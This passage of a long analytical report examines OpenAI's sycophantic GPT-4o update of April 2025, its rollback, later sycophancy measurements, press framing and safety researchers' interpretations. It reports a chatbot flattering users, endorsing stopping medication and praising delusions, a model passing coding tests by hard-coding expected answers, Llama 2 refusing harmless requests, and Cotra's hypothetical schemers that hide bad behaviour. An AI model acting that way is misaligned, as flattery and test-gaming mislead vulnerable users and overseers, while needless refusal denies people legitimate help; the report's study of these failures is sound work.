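OpenAI and the newspaper differ on whether anyone identified the problem before launch. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, or if OpenAI counted complaints about over-the-top language as complaints about tone. The newspaper's account is more damaging because it means the responsible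 team had identified the fault as sycophancy, rather than just sensing that something was wrong. It is also more believable, since OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

Later accounts have been imprecise about the testers' focus. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", but OpenAI said only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

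Hill and Valentino-DeVries also put more emphasis than OpenAI did on how often people came back, reporting that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI included "usage patterns" in its description of A/B tests but attributed the launch to positive signals from the trial users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the decision to start tracking usage in early 2023 had been controversial within the company. If HH was too eager to keep people talking, the trait that bothered the testers may well have improved the usage figures.

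According to the newspaper, OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose among several versions. Picking the version users like best is a way of optimizing for approval, even without further training. It works like keeping the highest-scoring of several replies, as Shapira and colleagues did. With only a handful of versions, the effect would be modest, but it would add to any effect the thumbs signal had already had in training.

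The decision to release the update may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI has not said how often its testers find a new version slightly off, or how many of those versions turned out to be fine. If testers reported similar doubts about most updates, the company could learn very little from their warning about this one.

### What the rollback restored

In its first post, OpenAI told users they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, the version from late March, and it was sycophantic too. OpenAI did not want to go further back because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

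Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates therefore also covered GG. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes users' warnings that spread over about ten days and then rose steeply after the April update.

Users did not get back exactly what they had in early April, because OpenAI had also adjusted the restored model's system prompt. OpenAI confirmed this in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default.

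Journalists who tried the restored model got mixed results. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It said she might be one metaphorically, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". When a Reddit user proposed in May to match spare lids with people who owned the right jars, ChatGPT told the user not to quit their job.

Tangermann, in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*, tried similar prompts and compared the chatbot to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. ChatGPT responded cautiously to a scheme for people to mail the coins from their piggy banks to a central office, pointing out that the postage could cost more than the coins were worth. But it praised the idea of peeling other people's oranges for money, and when told that the user had quit their job to do it, it replied, "Wow, you went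 all in — respect!"

Two weeks after the rollback, Wilkins wrote in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society* that there was little evidence of a fix. Wilkins describes a musician who pretended to be in a paranoid crisis and told ChatGPT that pop singers were sending the musician coded messages in song lyrics. ChatGPT answered, "You are not delusional." Wilkins does not say when this exchange took place, so it may have involved the April update.

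Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, ran his own tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), posted on 8 May under the name sjadler, he also asked what OpenAI's tests would have shown if it had run any for sycophancy. He concluded that the problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI "might have even over-corrected", as Tangermann quotes him. A model can praise some bad ideas and also needlessly contradict some good ones.

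Adler also thought that OpenAI had not known the extent of the problem until users complained on Reddit and Twitter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer the partial explanation that the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

### Whether ChatGPT flatters less now

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. In training, it had rated how sycophantic replies were in conversations resembling real ones and used the ratings as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts chosen because they could draw out bad replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies to real users from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast GPT-5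 model than in the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI reported them itself and does not say whether the scorer it used for testing was independent of the one it used for training. If they were the same, part of the gain may come from the model learning what the scorer rewards, a milder form of the mistake in the April A/B test. The percentages are also relative, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

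The comparison also cannot show how much of the April fault the rollback removed. Its baseline was the latest GPT-4o in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI has never published a score for HH or GG.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that responses falling short of OpenAI's standards had dropped by 65–80%, and introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. These results concern distress more than flattery and compare two versions of GPT-5, so they can't be combined with the August figures.

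OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gave more of the company's own results. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses, against 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI had also worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a new benchmark. The article also cites two outside studies. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

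*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit, examined how much flattery remained in GPT-5. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which developers use to send prompts from their own software. Another language model played a user who raised conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic ideas, or amateur science. For the website tests, research assistants copied the messages in by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (such as sycophancy) and four protective ones (such as pushing back), and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

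On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by strength. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back. Because of the weighting, that average could mean mild praise in most replies or strong praise in about one in three. The grading was also rough, since the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41.

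In the audit, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Most researchers test models through the API, so their results may not describe the product people use. An earlier benchmark, which tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August, found roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found almost the reverse. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain the difference, though the team could not confirm what had changed.

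Their simulated users were far from typical, and the test accounts had no memory of earlier conversations. The Science study, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford, covers more ordinary situations. Cheng's team tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and WTOP News reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and The Decoder reports that the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. When one person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". Both percentages are averages over all 11 models, so they do not show whether GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

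Anthropic published sycophancy rates for Claude in 2026, which Willison quotes. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are also self-reported, but they show how much the rate can depend on the subject. Several of the worst screenshots from April involved prophets and spiritual awakenings, and a release test made up mostly of mathematics and coding questions would miss a fault concentrated in conversations like these.

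These numbers can't be used to rank the two companies because they measure different things. OpenAI's 0.145 is an average score on prompts chosen to cause trouble, while Anthropic's 9% is a share of real conversations about personal matters. Kirgis and colleagues counted behaviours per turn in conversations designed to go wrong, and the Stanford team compared models with people. Within each study, newer OpenAI models generally did better than GPT-4o where the results distinguish them, and this agreement across studies is the best evidence of real improvement.

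### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May post, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and listed six other changes. The evidence on whether it kept these promises is uneven.

| Promise | What is known |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025. |
| Treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good | Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no launch that OpenAI blocked over sycophancy. |
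| In some cases, let volunteers try a model early in an "alpha" phase | Unclear. OpenAI's account of its sycophancy work on GPT-5 mentions only A/B tests. |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Unclear. OpenAI has not described a later decision in the detail it gave for April. |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI measured sycophancy in both for GPT-5. |
| Better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and other behaviour in October 2025. |
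| Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations | Partly kept. OpenAI published test results for the update of 3 October, but more than three weeks later. |

OpenAI has made its clearest progress in measuring sycophancy. In April, its A/B test measured only whether users liked the model, but by August the company was also using A/B tests to check how often the model flattered them. Its promise to block launches is harder to assess, because outsiders rarely learn about updates a company decides not to release.

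OpenAI's first post in April made a promise about long-term satisfaction and offered users more ways to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). By November, users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

It is less clear that OpenAI replaced daily use with long-term satisfaction as its goal. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether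 people return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

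## How the first news reports presented the failure

News reports in the last days of April 2025 included almost nothing about reward signals or uneasy testers, because OpenAI did not describe either until 2 May. The first reporters relied on users' screenshots and a few short posts by Sam Altman, and they took much of their vocabulary from him. The headlines changed as OpenAI released more of its own account.

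### How OpenAI's words became headlines

ChatGPT's tone was in the news before the April update. The technology site Ars Technica ran a story about it on 21 April, and Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025) is a copy of that story. The Hustle's *Sycophancy is making bots too nice*, an undated newsletter item that cites Ars Technica, used the technical name for the fault, sycophancy, and connected it to RLHF.

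The Decoder covered the April update in one article that it kept extending as the story changed. On 26 April it reported the release under a headline about "a more intuitive GPT-4o". Two days later, a new headline quoted Altman calling ChatGPT "annoying". On 29 April the site reported the rollback for free users, and on 30 April it attributed the problem to the weight OpenAI had given thumbs-up clicks in training.

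Headline writers took the words "personality" and "annoying" from Altman's post of 27 April. "Annoying" appears in the headlines of Nolan's story in Fortune, Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) and The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why*, which first appeared in the business magazine Inc. Live Science also used the word, as did Stewart, Linford and Ronald in *OpenAI pulls ‘annoying’ and ‘sycophantic’ ChatGPT version* for CNN. The word was convenient because reporters could quote the chief executive instead of establishing independently that anything was wrong. But it describes a user's reaction, and someone whom the chatbot congratulates for giving up their medication may not be annoyed.

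The Verge used Altman's other word, "glaze". In *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, Peters reports that an X user complained of a "very yes-man like" ChatGPT less than ten minutes after Altman announced the update, and that Altman soon agreed that it "glazes too much". Engadget used its own insult, "ass-kissing weirdo", and quoted Altman's sentence below it. It also embedded an X post that called the update "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone", but its reporter neither explained nor repeated the word "misaligned".

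By 30 April some headlines were more serious. OpenAI had published its first explanation late the night before, and Peters quoted it in the title of *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*. The full headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) adds that the app was accused of being "dangerously" sycophantic, and the BBC's headline also used "dangerously". SiliconANGLE did not name anyone who made the accusation. Its evidence was the screenshots, including the one about medication. OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns".

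After that post, coverage led with testing. Roth's *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* also covered the training changes, but The Verge put testing in the headline and the testers' doubts in the subheading. OpenAI had a similar emphasis, writing two paragraphs on what had gone wrong in training and far more on how it reviews and releases models. None of the six process improvements it listed concerned the reward signals.

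Quotations became less reliable as the story spread. Ynetnews' *'We messed up'* attributes that phrase to Altman, whereas The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* quotes him as writing, "We missed the mark with last week's GPT-4o update". Ynetnews is the English site of an Israeli news organisation, and in its version of the medication screenshot ChatGPT says that it respects the user's journey, where other outlets have "honor". The phrase in its headline is therefore probably Altman's sentence translated into Hebrew and back into English. Ynetnews also reported that Altman had warned that the model could validate suicidal thoughts, a claim that does not appear in OpenAI's May post.

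### Twelve reports compared

The table compares twelve reports on the same questions. In the training column, "partly" means the writer repeated OpenAI's phrase about "short-term feedback" without explaining what the feedback did to the model. The alignment column includes writers who pointed out a conflict between the model's behaviour and OpenAI's intentions, even if they never used the word "alignment".

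The first eight reports were written before OpenAI's disclosures of 2 May. CNN's report is dated 2 May, but it draws only on OpenAI's earlier statements, so it belongs with this group.

| Report | What the headline or opening put first | Cause in training given | Thumbs ratings blamed | Alignment or an equivalent idea | Outside researcher quoted | Rollback treated as a partial fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
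| Nolan, Fortune, 29 April | "Annoying" personality | A guess | No | Yes, through the Model Spec | No | No |
| Bloomberg's *OpenAI Reverses Update That Made ChatGPT Fawning, Disingenuous*, about 30 April | Fawning replies | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| CTV News, about 30 April | A "quirk" | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Live Science, about 30 April | "Annoying" flattery | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
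| SiliconANGLE, 30 April | "Dangerously" sycophantic app | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| VentureBeat, 30 April | Flattery that supported delusions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goldman, Fortune, 1 May | A suck-up with "no easy fix" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CNN, 2 May | "Annoying" and "sycophantic" version | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tangermann, Futurism, 2 May | A "groveling sycophant" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Left open |
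| Roth, The Verge, after 2 May | Botched testing | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Decoder, after 2 May | A failed update | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, after 2 May | Flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Earlier papers only | Yes |

Of the eight earlier reports, three clearly linked the flattery to training, and two of those blamed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three discussed alignment or an equivalent idea, two quoted an outside researcher, and three treated the rollback as a partial fix. All four later reports explained the training and blamed the ratings, but only one mentioned alignment, only one treated the rollback as a partial fix, and none quoted an outside researcher.

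These twelve reports are not a representative sample of the press. All are in English, most come from technology desks, and they were chosen partly because their headlines differ. The groups are so small that one more report could noticeably change the shares. Some classifications are also judgement calls. For example, VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he is not counted as a researcher because he handles communications there. No published study appears to have examined the April and May coverage, so nobody has established how common each kind of story was.

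Most early reports did not use all the information available. In its post of 29 April, OpenAI mentioned thumbs ratings as a routine part of training and separately admitted to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Live Science combined the two and reported that, according to the statement, oversights with the feedback system were to blame, which is slightly more than OpenAI had written. VentureBeat had better evidence, because Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had written on X that training on short-term feedback had steered the model towards flattery. Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, acknowledged on Reddit within hours of the rollback that giving too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up responses was a mistake. By 30 April, reporters could name the ratings, but not the weakened primary reward signal, the missing sycophancy test or the testers'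 unease.

The later reports are more detailed but introduce an inaccuracy. OpenAI had written that it believed several changes "in aggregate" weakened the primary reward signal. The Decoder mentioned a collision of several changes, but then wrote that the system for handling thumbs ratings had weakened the primary signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* made the same claim without mentioning the other changes. Tangermann quoted OpenAI's sentence without its opening words, "But we believe in aggregate", right after a passage about the thumbs signal, so readers would naturally blame that signal alone. Roth more carefully reported the combination of changes and kept OpenAI's "may have".

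Ynetnews combined two separate mistakes by OpenAI, reporting that the company had given too much weight to thumbs-up feedback and too little to the experts who flagged odd behaviour. The feedback shaped the model during training, while the experts gave their opinion afterwards, when OpenAI was deciding whether to launch. Correcting only the launch decision would have left the same reward signal in place for the next update.

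*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a GPT-4o version from November 2024 as the one that OpenAI restored. But OpenAI wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version", which points to the March version, which was also sycophantic. Readers who believed that OpenAI had gone back five months would have had more reason to think the problem was over.

### Two Fortune stories, two days apart

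Fortune's two stories show how much the choice of sources and questions mattered. Nolan's story ran on Tuesday 29 April, before OpenAI had published any explanation, and its passage on the rollback was probably added later. She worked from posts on X, Altman's remarks and the Model Spec. In one of the posts, the writer Tim Urban joked that he felt "like Mark Twain" after giving ChatGPT some chapters of his manuscript. Nolan had asked OpenAI for comment outside its working hours and had not received a response. Her article mainly covers what users would have wanted to know that morning, which was what had happened to ChatGPT and whether Altman would fix it.

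Nolan had to rely on informed guesses about the cause. She thought OpenAI had probably been trying to optimize the chatbot for engagement. She also quoted Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, who suspected "a New Coke phenomenon". Coca-Cola introduced the New Coke recipe in 1985 after it did well in taste tests, but customers rejected it. Piper suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere.

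This was a good guess. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that the update had done well in its A/B tests. Piper's version leaves out training, since a company could make this mistake just by choosing between finished models. Nolan came close to addressing training when she wrote that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be a coder, a writer, an editor and an occasional shoulder to cry on, and that over-optimizing for one role may mean sacrificing another. She also took OpenAI's apparent failure to notice the fault as a sign that emotional responses are subjective and hard to catch in testing. That inference has held up less well, because some of OpenAI's testers had sensed the fault and the company launched the update anyway.

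Goldman's story appeared on Thursday 1 May in Eye on AI, Fortune's AI newsletter. The rollback was complete, and she asked whether it could solve the problem. She contacted three people rather than relying on public posts. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told her small improvements were possible but a full solution would need substantial changes to how developers train models. Simon Willison worried about people making "meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant to make them feel good. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, described the flattery as a side effect of training.

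She also described her own experience with ChatGPT, which had called her notes for an outline "a game-changer". She had enjoyed the compliments until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

Goldman also gave a broader account of the cause. She quoted a Stanford paper, co-authored by Koyejo, that calls sycophancy a "form of misalignment", and she presented it as a problem for the whole industry. The headline kept the tone of the earlier coverage, using "suck-up" to describe the model, and the word "misalignment" appeared only some way into the article.

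The two articles differ mainly because Goldman asked researchers about flattery in chatbots generally, instead of asking when ChatGPT would improve. Little of the difference depended on new facts. Goldman quoted OpenAI's first post, but it did little more than confirm that the update was sycophantic. Adler had sent his comments the day before the rollback, and the Stanford paper was probably already available when Nolan was writing. Both reporters pointed out that the model's behaviour conflicted with the Model Spec. Nolan presented this as ChatGPT breaking OpenAI's rules about flattery, while Goldman reported Adler's view that OpenAI had deployed a model with different goals from the ones the company wanted.

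Goldman never mentioned the thumbs ratings, and the only specific change she described was the one in the system prompt, although she added that the problem probably went deeper. She defined sycophancy as putting agreement ahead of accurate information, which fits some of the famous screenshots badly. A model that calls a novelty business "performance art" has not necessarily got a fact wrong. She explained why chatbots in general tend to flatter, but not why ChatGPT had become so much worse in one particular week. Nolan at least told readers that a recent series of updates had changed something.

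### What each frame explained and what it hid

A frame is the aspect of an event that a report presents first, and therefore what readers think the event is about. Coverage of the April update used four main frames, and articles often used more than one.

Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that "this bug in ChatGPT's personality" was "a big story" and that several journalists had already contacted him about it. The description fits what most users noticed, which was a change in how ChatGPT talked. It also fits OpenAI's aim, which was to improve the model's default personality.

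This framing treats flattery as a matter of taste, so offering a choice of personalities looks like the remedy. Altman replied to one complaint by saying that OpenAI would eventually need to offer "multiple options", and Jang told Reddit users that some people had liked the recent version's outgoing, emoji-rich style. A choice of personalities would help people who dislike compliments, but those most susceptible to flattery could keep choosing a flattering one.

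The Inc. story in The Star went furthest in presenting the failure as a matter of personality. It treated the episode as good customer service, in which Altman found "a customer sore spot" on Friday and his team shipped a first fix by Sunday. It also included one of the best clues in the early coverage to the cause of the flattery. In October 2024, Jang had told the Financial Times that she used to find ChatGPT annoying because it was touchy and preachy. Her team tried to train it to be cheerful and polite instead, and realised that the result "was maybe overly friendly". OpenAI had therefore seen training overshoot in this direction six months before the April update. The story used the interview only to illustrate how hard it is to get a chatbot's tone right.

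Some reporters focused on the danger to users, which they recognized as a worse problem than ChatGPT's irritating tone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes the clearest example, which comes from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", an answer that would be unacceptable in any style.

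But this user was pretending, like many of the people behind the other screenshots. SiliconANGLE described the medication exchange and the toaster joke one after the other, without indicating which message might have been sincere. Presenting the failure as a danger also leaves its cause unexplained. It makes the danger seem over once the company withdraws the product, although SiliconANGLE noted that Reddit users had been complaining of a "praise bias" since the start of the year.

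Some early reports presented the failure as a lapse in testing. This account has the strongest evidence, because OpenAI admitted the lapse in detail. It also holds people responsible, because the company had heard its testers' doubts and chose to launch. Readers can check whether OpenAI behaves differently next time. Even before the company's May post, VentureBeat, which writes for businesses that buy AI, advised its readers to ask suppliers how often they retune a chatbot's personality and whether customers can reverse the change. It also suggested that some companies might switch to models they run themselves, so that no supplier could alter them overnight.

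OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, however, and its A/B test worked as designed, so "screwed up testing" misleadingly suggests a slip in a sound procedure. The phrase also leaves out the training that came before the tests. Better tests might have kept the April update from the public, but they would not have explained why OpenAI's training had produced a model that flattered users. Roth pointed out that Rolling Stone had heard from people whose relatives had delusions that ChatGPT supported before the update existed. A single failed review cannot explain that earlier behavior.

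Some reports presented the episode as a failure of training. Only this frame explains where the behaviour came from and gives readers a reason to expect the same fault in other companies' chatbots. CNN touched on it by quoting Carro's remark that all current models are sycophantic to some degree, but said little about how they become so. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the fullest version. It cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it, and concludes that alignment means balancing agreeableness against accuracy, helpfulness and ethics. Its publisher teaches people to build AI systems, so it had the advantage of a specialist audience.

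*How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*, a comment piece in The Guardian (Stokel-Walker, 2025), called the flattery a "warning shot" about problems to come, but confidently gave the wrong technical explanation for it. Stokel-Walker traced the flattery to the leaked system prompt, arguing that OpenAI had told the model to mirror users in order to extend engagement. The line he quoted tells the model to match the user's vibe and tone but does not mention engagement. In a post the next day, OpenAI blamed changes in training and mentioned the system prompt only as a quick way to limit the damage.

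Explaining the flattery as a result of training can make it seem like nobody's fault, even when the explanation is right. If flattery is a side effect of how everyone trains chatbots, readers may not ask why OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' clicks without testing for flattery, the most obvious thing those clicks might reward, or why it released the model after its own staff had said that something felt off.

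## How researchers and safety commentators read it

Safety researchers warned about sycophantic AI before ChatGPT existed. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the clearest warnings in a 2021 essay for the blog Cold Takes. When the April screenshots appeared, some commentators saw a small version of the problem she had described. Others blamed the use of clicks in training, OpenAI's tests or its commercial interests, and a few doubted that the episode had much to do with alignment.

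### What Cotra predicted in 2021

Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no references to check and can only watch how the candidates behave in a trial. "Saints" want to look after the child's interests, "sycophants" do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and "schemers" behave well until they get the job and then follow plans of their own. All three could pass the trial. The child stands for the people who train a powerful model and judge it mainly by its outward behaviour.

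Cotra wrote that a sycophant model would "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval." This is dangerous because the people giving approval make mistakes. Suppose a model that advises investors earns approval when its customers seem to be making a lot of money. It could learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very well until they collapse. If the developers later noticed this and marked such advice down, the model might become honest, or it might "just learn to cover their tracks better". Cotra wrote that with a capable enough model, it is not clear how anyone would tell the difference.

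The April update closely matched the first part of this prediction. OpenAI rewarded approval, users approved of replies that seemed good when they read them, and the model learned to produce more of them. OpenAI later corrected the behaviour when it trained GPT-5, as Cotra expected developers to do.

The rest of the prediction fits less well. Cotra's sycophant pursues a single goal, whereas GPT-4o also earned reward for correct and safe answers, and nobody has published evidence that it was planning to win approval. A habit of praising people, strengthened by training, explains the screenshots just as well. Cotra allowed for this, noting that optimists expect advanced models to act "largely out of habit" and find her three characters too human. She was writing about models that outwit the people judging them. The April update may have misled some of the people it praised, but its flattery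 was so crude that thousands of others recognised it within days. It did not hide bad news or tamper with evidence, as her sycophants might, and it offered no evidence about schemers.

Later writers have sometimes ignored this gap. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which explains the episode for readers interested in regulation, defines AI sycophancy using Cotra's phrase about single-mindedly pursuing human approval, then describes the April update. Cotra used the phrase to describe a far more dangerous kind of model than a chatbot that praises bad business plans.

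### Getting the proxy instead of the goal

Steven Adler and Sanmi Koyejo both treated the episode as a real but small alignment failure, in which OpenAI trained the model on proxies and it became good at those proxies. "It's extremely hard to align a model to the precise values you want," Adler told Goldman. Koyejo told her that a sycophantic model may give the same person different answers depending on small differences in wording, which makes it unreliable as well as irritating.

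Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, gave the most detailed technical explanation. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he called the episode partly a standard case of over-optimization, in which training pushes so hard on a proxy that the real goal suffers. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimized model also earns high reward on new examples, but the reward doesn't fully capture what the developer wanted. OpenAI's A/B test fits over-optimization, because people who had played no part in the training also liked the new version.

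Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people see a flattering reply, and 20 click thumbs-up and 5 click thumbs-down. Another 1,000 see an honest reply, and 10 click thumbs-up and 10 click thumbs-down. The flattering reply gets 80% positive clicks and the honest one 50%, although more than 97% of the people in each group don't click either button.

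He also wrote that, given several rewards, reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest one", meaning that it improves whichever score is easiest to raise. This is often true, since a model can add a compliment to almost any reply more easily than it can improve the argument, but not always. Training follows the weighted total of the rewards, so a strong enough penalty for flattery cancels the gain from compliments.

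Lambert's textbook also describes an overshoot in the opposite direction, when chat models in 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2, refused harmless requests. One typical reply declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. Lambert writes that blaming the training method would be inaccurate, because the developers' own guidelines had set the balance between safety and usefulness. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o, since RLHF makes overshooting likely but the company decides which behaviors to encourage and how strongly.

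The book uses April 2025 as its concrete example of misalignment, and illustrates it with the unverified "god" and "prophet" screenshot.

This is the best-supported explanation of the flattery, but it doesn't show whether a more careful company would have avoided it.

### Whether to train on users' reactions at all

Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for about three days in November 2023, wrote over the weekend of the complaints that models with "a mandate to be a people pleaser at all costs" become flatterers. VentureBeat also quoted his view that this was "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" rather than a mistake peculiar to OpenAI. He said the same thing was happening in Microsoft's Copilot.

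After OpenAI published its second post, Shear set out his reasoning on X. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers can teach it to copy their surface without understanding their purpose, while reinforcement learning leads it to find shortcuts to a high score. Shortcuts do little harm when the score comes from mathematics problems, he reasoned, because the worst result is a correct answer that does not hold up under scrutiny. But when the score comes from users, the easiest shortcut may be to change what they think and feel, and Shear wrote that the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS".

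The experiment with simulated user ratings by Williams and colleagues supports Shear's main point, since their chatbot learned which users it could encourage in destructive habits. GPT-4o is not known to have been that selective. But Shear was too relaxed about the alternative, automatic scoring, which models can also exploit. That spring, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become notorious for passing programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code.

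"Inevitable" is also too strong, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts. Who does the rating probably matters. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped develop its reinforcement learning methods, as saying that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Schulman called the question important and understudied. If he is right, a company could reduce sycophancy and still use human ratings by having people other than the prompt writers judge the answers.

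Ryan Lowe, another former OpenAI researcher, was more cautious than Shear. He was glad that OpenAI had published its fuller account but called any use of thumbs-up data in training risky, writing, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong." His claim needs less evidence than Shear's and fits what OpenAI disclosed.

OpenAI did not accept either conclusion. It said the thumbs data was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it promised in its first post to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A long-term signal might penalise advice that people come to regret, but it would still come from users, so by Shear's argument it would reward a model for influencing them over months instead of minutes. Removing users' feedback also has a drawback, because the preferences of hired raters, as Lambert points out in his book, are themselves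 only a proxy for what later users want. He discusses users' own reactions, such as asking for a new answer or closing the window, as a possible way to close that gap.

### Tests, and who could stop the launch

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, focused on the release decision. He called OpenAI's failure "a five-alarm fire" because the company had no test for a behaviour its own Model Spec forbids, and then overruled the people who sensed that something was wrong.

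Mowshowitz mainly argued that when testers feel a model is off, even if they can't say why, OpenAI should find out the reason before dismissing the feeling. He invoked Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there. He would have given the testers something close to a veto. He also wanted a test for every rule in the Model Spec that a model might break, and a serious effort to imagine failures that the Spec doesn't mention. In his view, OpenAI kept testing for particular known dangers and "not for worrisome things in general".

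Lambert was more sympathetic to the same decision. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and that nearly all of them looked good for this one, and he noted that AI researchers make their careers by improving measurable scores. Given how little the companies know about their own models, he was impressed that such failures don't happen more often. He still thought OpenAI had trusted its data too much, and quoted Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right."

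OpenAI's decision to launch is easier to excuse than its failure to test for sycophancy. The testers' warning was vague, but OpenAI had already published a rule against sycophancy and could have written a test for it before the launch.

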